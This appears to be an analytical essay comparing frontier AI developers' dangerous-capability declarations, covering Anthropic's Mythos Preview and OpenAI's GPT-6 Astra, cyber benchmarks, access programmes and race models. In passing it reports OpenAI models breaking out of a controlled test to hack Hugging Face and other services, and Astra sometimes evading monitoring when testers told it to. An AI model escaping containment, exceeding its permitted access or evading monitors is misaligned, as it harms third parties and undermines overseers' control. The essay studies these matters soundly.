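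In April, outsiders had to take most of this on trust, because over 99% of the flaws did not yet have a fix and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. For some, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once Anthropic releases the document, which it promised to do within 135 days of reporting each flaw. A bluffing developer would expose itself within months, so these claims are more credible than an ordinary boast. But a matching hash proves only that Anthropic had the document in April, and readers still have to judge how serious the flaw is.

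Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was partly an estimate. Its contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The team reasoned that if the rest were as accurate, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. But the team had sent the most serious-looking reports for checking, so the rest may be less reliable. Even half as many flaws would be far more than Anthropic had found with earlier models.

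Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's hacking ability only with that of its own models, but said that the model's coding scores were the highest of any model yet developed. A rival could conclude that Anthropic had made a large jump in hacking within one generation of models, but could not tell how far ahead of OpenAI or Google that put the company. Anthropic wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers who were not committed to releasing them safely.

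Carlini and colleagues also disclosed that they had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack. They attributed its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A rival improving the same skills could therefore expect hacking ability to come with them. The researchers did not explain how Anthropic had achieved these improvements, which is what a rival would most want to know.

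### An announced capability, with no cyber threshold

The Mythos Preview announcement became famous for the model's hacking ability, but Anthropic did not declare that the model had crossed a formal cybersecurity threshold, because its policy has none. The formal finding was in biology, where Anthropic considered the CB-1 threshold likely crossed.

In the system card, Anthropic said that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes Anthropic as also saying in the card that the decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commenter argued that Anthropic was responding to a specific threat the policy did not cover, and rejected the gloomier reading that the policy had failed to restrain a dangerous release.

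Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is in one way more informative than its ASL-3 activation. No rule required the restriction, and Anthropic imposed it because of test results, whereas it had decided to activate ASL-3 before seeing any. But a company that is free to decide can also have commercial reasons for limiting a release, such as giving its most valuable customers something that others cannot buy. Journalists repeated both the warning and the praise. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune on the day of the announcement, reported the company's fear of unprecedented cybersecurity risks and called the model Anthropic's most advanced.

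The Responsible Scaling Policy did apply in a smaller way. If Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* quotes the system card, in which Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview met this description. This formal judgement about progress compared the model only with Opus 4.6. The essay accuses Anthropic of publishing the discussion too late, and the dispute is partly about when the model's release began. Anthropic treated 7 April as the date, although many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

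### Who got access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations restricted access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Participants were to use the model for defence, by finding flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

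Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models. Anthropic had given them access to its model for security work, and did not say in its announcement whether they could use that access to compare models. But their engineers could see how the model performed, which gave the three companies better evidence than everyone else got from a press release. OpenAI, Meta and xAI were not among the launch partners.

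Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. The credits cost Anthropic only the computing needed to honour them, which may be much less than their face value, and they introduced large customers to an expensive product. Anthropic probably gave up more in lost sales by withholding the model from everyone else.

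Anthropic said in a risk report that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other work. The company could therefore use the model to help build the next one, while most competitors had no access to it. A rival that looked only at the products Anthropic sold would have underestimated what the company had.

Anthropic said from the start that it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. In June it released a more capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a few trusted partners. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic launched an expanded programme with three levels of access. Security professionals could apply, and the company moved existing Glasswing members into one of the levels.

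### Astra's three statements

Most developers announce a rating when they release a model, but on 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI gave no scores, but rivals learned almost at once that it had an unreleased model that might be well beyond GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time, which it had rated High.

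A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. It did not say which condition the model met, but it said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step," which closely follows the first condition.

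OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company's experts tested this. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools, and let it divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the public release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

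These results are strong, but they don't show whether Astra can do the same to "many" critical systems, or to other kinds of targets such as industrial equipment. OpenAI also considered its other tests when making its decision, and Irregular, which tested the model separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still had to judge how far to generalise from the results.

The benchmark scores are less clear-cut than the headlines suggested. OpenAI reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, but warned that contamination might have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different old flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore made a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on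 these than Sol, and it also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Both tests measure whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. ExploitGym has 869 tasks and gives no credit for partial progress, while ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts and gives credit for intermediate steps. The ExploitGym score shows plenty of room for improvement, which an investor who saw only the 100% might miss.

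OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Each of its statements told a rival something different:

| What a rival might want to know | 7 August | 1 September | 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Possibly Critical in cybersecurity | Critical in cybersecurity | The same; High in biology; below High in automating AI research |
| Progress since GPT-5.6 Sol | "Significant advancements," without scores | Much higher success on recent browser flaws | Reverse engineering: 99.2% against 68.7%. OpenAI's sandbox test: 10 of 22 targets against 1 |
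| Token efficiency | Nothing | Far fewer tokens on recent browser flaws | About a quarter as many on reverse engineering |
| Release date | None; delay possible | "Soon" | That day |

Token efficiency may be the most useful of these to a competitor. If Astra had beaten Sol by using many more tokens, a rival could perhaps have matched it by letting an existing model run for longer. Because Astra got better results with fewer tokens, that approach is less promising, and the rival probably needs a better model. The rival could not work out OpenAI's costs from these figures, though, because a larger model can cost more to run per token.

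None of the statements gave the amount of computing power OpenAI used to train Astra. The system card discloses little about the training method beyond the use of diverse data and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Competitors already use both. OpenAI also withheld the names and configurations of the products Astra had broken into, and how the exploits worked, because many users might still be running unpatched versions. These omissions are reasonable, but they prevent rivals from repeating the most important tests on their own models.

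Rivals could not repeat the tests through the public product either. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central reported that ordinary users could get help with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, but not with creating exploits. The scores in the 1 September announcement came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, so they do not measure what most customers could buy.

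OpenAI's rating for automated AI research bears more directly on whether a lead will grow, because a developer whose model can do its researchers' work may pull further ahead with each generation. OpenAI found that Astra solved 78% of a set of real problems from its research experiments, better than Sol but below the score that would suggest a High rating. A rival that took "Critical" to mean that OpenAI had automated its research would therefore have been badly wrong.

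OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also included some unflattering results. Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and the model could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try. A company that cared only about promotion would have had little reason to put this in a short launch summary, though the admission also makes the model sound formidable.

### What OpenAI paused

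OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 delayed its research, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than its announcements. They are less clear as evidence about Astra, because OpenAI had another reason to stop work, an incident that did not involve Astra. In July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

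| What OpenAI paused | Main reason it gave | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident | A restricted form fairly soon; the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
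| Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls | The possible Critical rating | As each task met the controls; many were still waiting on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Stricter safety requirements for training | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Not specified | Still on hold on 1 September |

On 18 August OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's possible rating as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause to the incident alone. A company with a much weaker model would also have had to secure its systems after such a break-in, so a rival should not have taken the two-week pause as confirmation that Astra was exceptionally capable. OpenAI imposed the pause on Astra work that began on 7 August because of the rating, so that pause is more relevant.

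OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls and prioritized safety work when deciding what to restart. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but by the time it declared on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold, it also judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run four days before the declaration.

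OpenAI said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but did not quantify either. It did say that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. Unlike a pause, this extra demand for computing lasts as long as the monitoring does, and a rival that monitors less can use the difference for research.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. Competitors learned on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold, and two weeks later that it had restarted on 28 August. They could not tell how long the run would take or how far behind schedule it was, but they had reason to expect that the models after Astra would arrive somewhat later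 than OpenAI had planned.

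## Independent tests of whether the declaring developer was ahead

Outside testers have given the declaring developer's model and its rivals' models the same tasks for four of the declarations. In three of these cases, the developer was level with or behind its strongest rival in general ability. Anthropic probably did lead in one part of hacking in the spring of 2026, though people still dispute the size of its lead.

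### General ability at the time of each declaration

OpenAI's o3 had been on sale for five weeks when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. METR has since compared the two models by their "time horizon," the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need, which METR times or estimates for a set of software and research tasks. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

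METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of 121 minutes for o3 and 101 minutes for Opus 4. The intervals, which show roughly what range of values fits the data, are 74 to 201 minutes for o3 and 58 to 170 for Opus 4. METR calculates them by repeating the estimate many times with random draws from its 228 tasks and from the models' attempts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often changes an estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

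The two intervals overlap so much that METR's figures can't settle which model was better. This doesn't prove that the models were equal. Both attempted the same tasks, and a selection that happened to suit o3 would often have suited Opus 4 too, so the gap between them is probably less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. But the gap favours o3, so there is no sign here that the first company to declare was ahead. (METR did not test biology, which was the subject of the ASL-3 decision, so Opus 4 could still have been the more dangerous model there.)

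The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, separates the two models more clearly. In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, o3 scored 147.1 and Opus 4 scored 143.0, and their intervals do not overlap. The best available model has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Opus 4 was about three and a half months behind.

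The table makes the same comparison for later declarations. For September 2026, it also includes two indices from Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests commercial models. Intervals are in brackets where the testers published them.

| Declaration | Measure | Declaring developer's model | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3, May 2025 | Time horizon, minutes | Claude Opus 4: 101 (58–170) | OpenAI's o3: 121 (74–201) |
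| The same | Capabilities Index | Claude Opus 4: 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | OpenAI's o3: 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| OpenAI, High in biology, August 2025 | Capabilities Index | GPT-5: 150.0 | xAI's Grok 4: 146.9 (145.3–148.5) |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Capabilities Index | GPT-5.3-Codex: 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | Claude Opus 4.6: 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | Capabilities Index | GPT-6 Astra: 167 | Claude Fable 5.1: 165 |
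| The same | Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 |
| The same | Coding Agent Index | GPT-6 Astra: 62 | Claude Fable 5.1: 62 |

GPT-5 is the only model in the table that was clearly ahead when its developer made the declaration. But OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent the same rating three weeks earlier, so the rating did not coincide with OpenAI taking the lead.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 1.2 points higher, a difference equal to about one month of progress and well within the uncertainty. OpenAI declared that its model had crossed a cyber threshold and Anthropic had none to declare, so anyone who ranked the companies by their declarations would have seen a gap between two models of nearly equal general ability.

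Astra's two-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, is also small compared with the intervals for other leading models that summer, which extend about three points either way. Astra's score was also close to what the trend predicted for the next leading model. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 3 September, passes through 165, with a range of 162 to 171. OpenAI's first Critical model was therefore a fairly ordinary advance in general ability, whatever its hacking ability.

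Artificial Analysis scored Astra and Fable 5.1 equally on both of its indices, although Astra cost $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra used about a third as many output tokens to get the same score. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line work, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 did better on scientific programming and on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks.

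A tie like this depends on how the tester weights each task. Artificial Analysis counts AA-Briefcase for 15% of the Intelligence Index and Terminal-Bench for 10%. It had also just introduced the harder version of Terminal-Bench and a new test of business workflows, and Astra led on both. Under the previous set of tests, Fable 5.1 might have come out ahead.

### The simulated network attack

A company could be level with its rivals in general and still have the best hacking model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from several companies on the same simulated attack, a 32-step takeover of a small company's computer network. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

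Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both completed fewer than Opus 4.6. OpenAI had declared a High cyber rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, but that model did worse on this test than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same day without a cyber rating. GPT-5.3-Codex's average is less certain because AISI gave it only five full-length runs, compared with ten for Opus 4.6.

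OpenAI had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI initially reported that the model had finished the network attack in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 steps on that attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 also solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest stand-alone hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available, unlike Mythos.

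Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The new version appears twice as successful, but ten attempts per model is a small sample, and Fisher's exact test can show how easily chance would produce such a result.

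If the two models are equally good, luck alone decides how many of the 9 successes in 20 attempts belong to Mythos Preview. There are 167,960 ways to pick 9 attempts out of 20. Mythos Preview has exactly 6 of the 9 in 25,200 of them and 7 or more in another 5,860, which together make up 18.5% of the total. Because luck could equally have favored GPT-5.5, we double this figure to get a two-sided p-value of 0.37.

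Two equally good models would therefore produce a gap at least this large in 37% of such experiments. This is not the same as a 37% chance that the models are equally good. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as established, so these 20 attempts don't establish a lead, though they don't rule one out either. If each model had kept the same success rate over 40 attempts, the p-value would have been about 0.01.

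AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The newer Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The same test gives a p-value of 0.21 for 3 successes against 0. Combining the two simulations, while comparing models only within each, gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

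Larger tests are more convincing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a set of 898 known software flaws, for which Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. The ratio is smaller than 6 to 3, but with so many tasks the p-value is about 0.02. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but most of the evidence suggests that Anthropic had a real lead in writing exploits.

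### Whether Anthropic overstated Mythos

In April, many people doubted that Anthropic had much of a lead. Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argued that Anthropic had announced a modest improvement as though it were a catastrophe. He pointed out that AI models had been finding and exploiting flaws for years. Claude Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 zero-days, some of them decades old, and Anthropic had described them in almost the same words.

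Newport also noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and called this "solid incremental progress." He suspected that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks.

One person who had examined the flaws observed that the Firefox attack worked only with some of the browser's usual protections switched off, and that it built on flaws Opus had found. Stanislav Fort, who works on AI security, asked eight cheap, openly available models about a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight found it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier concluded that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws Anthropic had found.

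Fort's result is weaker than it sounds. A reader commenting on Newport's article quoted caveats that AISLE, the company behind the experiment, had published with it. AISLE had shown the models the faulty function directly, often with a hint about what to look for, and it acknowledged that their performance was an upper limit on what they would achieve alone. It is much easier to spot a flaw in a short passage of code than to find that passage in a large program. AISLE answered that a well-designed search tool narrows the code down in the same way before asking the model, which may be true, but the experiment did not test it.

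The score on the CyberGym benchmark is weak evidence for either side. CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program using a flaw described to it. Epoch AI considers the benchmark nearly saturated, meaning the best models are close to the highest achievable score, and a nearly saturated test can't reveal a large improvement. Crashing a program is also much easier than taking control of it.

AISI's network attack test is better evidence against the idea that Anthropic had only tuned the model for benchmarks. No earlier model had completed the attack, and Mythos Preview got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average. But the network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, which is more cautious than the fearful newspaper coverage Newport was criticizing.

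The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, had used several AI tools before they got results from Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May, but spending on the search, including the credits Anthropic had given its partners, might explain part of the increase. A company can truthfully announce thousands of new flaws because it searched much harder, even if its model isn't much better at finding them.

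### What happened at the firms with access

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, offers the most detailed evidence on what Mythos Preview did in practice. He counted the software flaws publicly disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026 for two groups of firms. The first group was 13 firms with access to the model: the launch partners of Project Glasswing, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The second was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models.

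Mosk used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in disclosures at the Chinese firms from the change at the Glasswing firms, to avoid crediting Mythos with changes that affected the whole industry. This assumes that without Glasswing, disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate. He checked the assumption by testing for an effect as if the programme had begun a year earlier, and found none.

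The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by 0.784 on a logarithmic scale relative to the Chinese firms' disclosures, an increase of roughly 120% (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2). The Glasswing firms had been disclosing an average of 29 flaws a month, and the estimate implies about 36 more.

The number of high-impact flaws rose by a factor of two and a half, and complex flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as simple ones. Vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers benefited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' disclosed flaws within a month. After it, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that Mythos was only a marketing exercise.

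These results are weaker evidence on whether Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. The Chinese firms could use neither company's models, while the Glasswing firms could also use GPT-5.5 from late April, so some of the measured increase may be due to OpenAI's model. Mosk separately adjusted for Claude Opus 4.6 and other models available from February and still found an effect of Mythos, but this doesn't isolate the contribution of GPT-5.5, which was released after the launch.

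A more relevant comparison is with 26 large firms outside China that had no access to Mythos at first but could buy other American models. Against these firms the estimate is 0.339, an increase of about 40%. It is not statistically significant at the 5% level on Mosk's main test, but it is on a second test designed for small groups. This comparison stops in May 2026, because Anthropic then gave the model to many more organisations. The difference from the Chinese firms was also fairly small in the first two months (0.24 and 0.52), so the 0.339 estimate may be lower more because the period was short than because the comparison firms had better tools.

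The average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws per month before the launch and 32 per month afterwards. Yet reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos, also roughly tripled, and most of that rise came from people no vendor had credited in 2024. The firms' own staff account for only about a third of the total increase, although many records don't name a finder. Public AI tools, or the attention that Glasswing drew to these firms' code, may explain some of the rest. Mosk's study is good evidence that Mythos helped its users, but much weaker evidence that an OpenAI model with the same funding would have helped them less.

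### Unreleased models and differences in set-up

OpenAI almost certainly had some version of GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, because it released the model only 16 days later. An analyst who compared Mythos Preview with the best OpenAI model on sale that day would have seen a large lead. The gap between the companies' internal models may have been much smaller, but outsiders couldn't measure it.

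Public rankings can also hide a lead. Epoch AI's general index has OpenAI models in first place throughout the spring of 2026, but it does not include Mythos Preview, so anyone who relied on it in April would have missed a widely discussed model. Anthropic reached the top in June with Claude Fable 5, its first model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, as ProPakistani reported.

A single model name may cover several versions. Epoch AI found that some published tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing participants received a much stronger one. This explains part of the dispute over whether Mythos was ahead of GPT-5.5 or equal to it, since the two sides were sometimes describing different versions of Mythos.

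The results also depend on the token limits and tasks the tester chooses. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the network attack, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on the shorter hacking tasks, but the best models still get nearly perfect scores. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so these tasks can no longer show which model is better.

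METR found that the software a model works through can also change its score. On METR's older tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with one system and 78 with another, a drop of 17%, which is as large as the gap between o3 and Opus 4 in the January table. The difference almost disappeared on the newer tasks. Scores also become harder to compare when developers adapt a public measure. Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

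These problems are greatest for Astra's hacking ability, because the headline scores come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on ExploitGym of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos Preview scored 17.5% on the original version of the benchmark, with 157 exploits out of 898, but this doesn't establish that Astra was more than twice as good, because OpenAI used a different number of tasks and its own set-up. Mythos Preview was also five months old by then, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5, which it described as modestly better at hacking.

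Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is also hard to compare. The score fell to 39% on the newer flaws that OpenAI used to avoid contamination, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. To find out whether OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic, an outside tester would have to run Astra and Mythos 5 on the same new flaws, with the same token budget and both models' safeguards switched off.

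## What race models and a laboratory race predict

Independent testers usually found the declaring developer level with or behind its strongest rival in general ability, but a rival often has to react before it sees such tests. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warns that a competitor that sees the results of a dangerous-capability test may realise it is falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up, because a model with dangerous abilities is often more capable in general. It adds that sharing results before a release could alert competitors to a coming product and lead them to rush their own. Its authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies that later made most of the declarations.

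As a partial remedy, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other only that a model has passed certain thresholds, set those thresholds high, and withhold the details until release. OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August 2026 came close to this because it named a threshold but gave no scores.

The worry is that a declaration changes what a rival believes about who leads, and that a rival that thinks it is behind takes more risks. Most formal models of technology races start with what the competitors know about each other and predict how much risk they will take.

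### Two teams that know who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s, and success is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.

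A losing team gets a payoff of 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e is the teams' "enmity", or how much each minds the other winning. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − d, because it has to make up the whole gap by taking risks. Its expected payoff would then be almost s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore compete only if

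s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

If the leader chooses a safety level above d/e, the follower will undercut it and win. A level below d/e adds risk without helping the leader, which would have won anyway. So the leader chooses d/e, or full safety if d is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, which extends the model.

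With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. If the leader in the first case chose 0.3 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.1, which would give it nearly a 10% chance of success. The follower would take that chance because, with e = 1, it gets nothing by losing. If the leader stays at 0.2, the follower would need a safety level below zero to win.

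In this race model, the team that is ahead always wins, and only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. The leader cuts corners because it knows that the follower is close enough to overtake it by cutting corners itself. Shevlane and colleagues had a different worry, that a company would cut corners after learning that it was behind.

The response also depends on how bad it is to lose. If e is 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one that is 0.6 ahead chooses full safety. Bova and colleagues studied lowering e through a "windfall clause", a promise by developers to donate much of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. Suppose e is 1, the winner must donate half the prize, and developers consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Under their formula, the effective enmity falls to 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead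 would choose a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2. The same news about a lead could therefore be much less dangerous in an industry where the losers still do fairly well.

### Whether ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows everyone's.

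In the model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more, so a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety. The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What the teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 |
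|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A modern developer can test its own models, so it is closer to the second situation, in which each team knows only its own capability. A declaration moves the industry part of the way towards the third, in which every team's capability is public. This can make the race safer or more dangerous. When enmity between teams (e) is 0.5 and the importance of capability relative to safety (μ) is 1, full publicity reduces the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. When e is 1 and μ is 2, it increases the chance from 33% to 42%.

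The reason is that publicity changes which teams take big risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong team takes big risks if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams. With e = 1, μ = 1 and full publicity, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

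These figures are averages, and the effect of publicity on a particular race depends on the gap between leader and follower. With e = 1 and μ = 1, a leader that has a capability of 0.8 and knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If everyone then learns that the follower is at 0.6, which makes the lead only 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the follower is instead at 0.2, the chance falls to 40%.

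Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found a similar pattern in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing to implement a dangerous military technology. When states learn about their rivals' capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close, which raises the risk. The paper also varies how much a small lead matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, whereas in the newer model a small lead may improve a state's chance of winning only slightly. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more.

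Another model gives a reason to expect restraint from a competitor that is well behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

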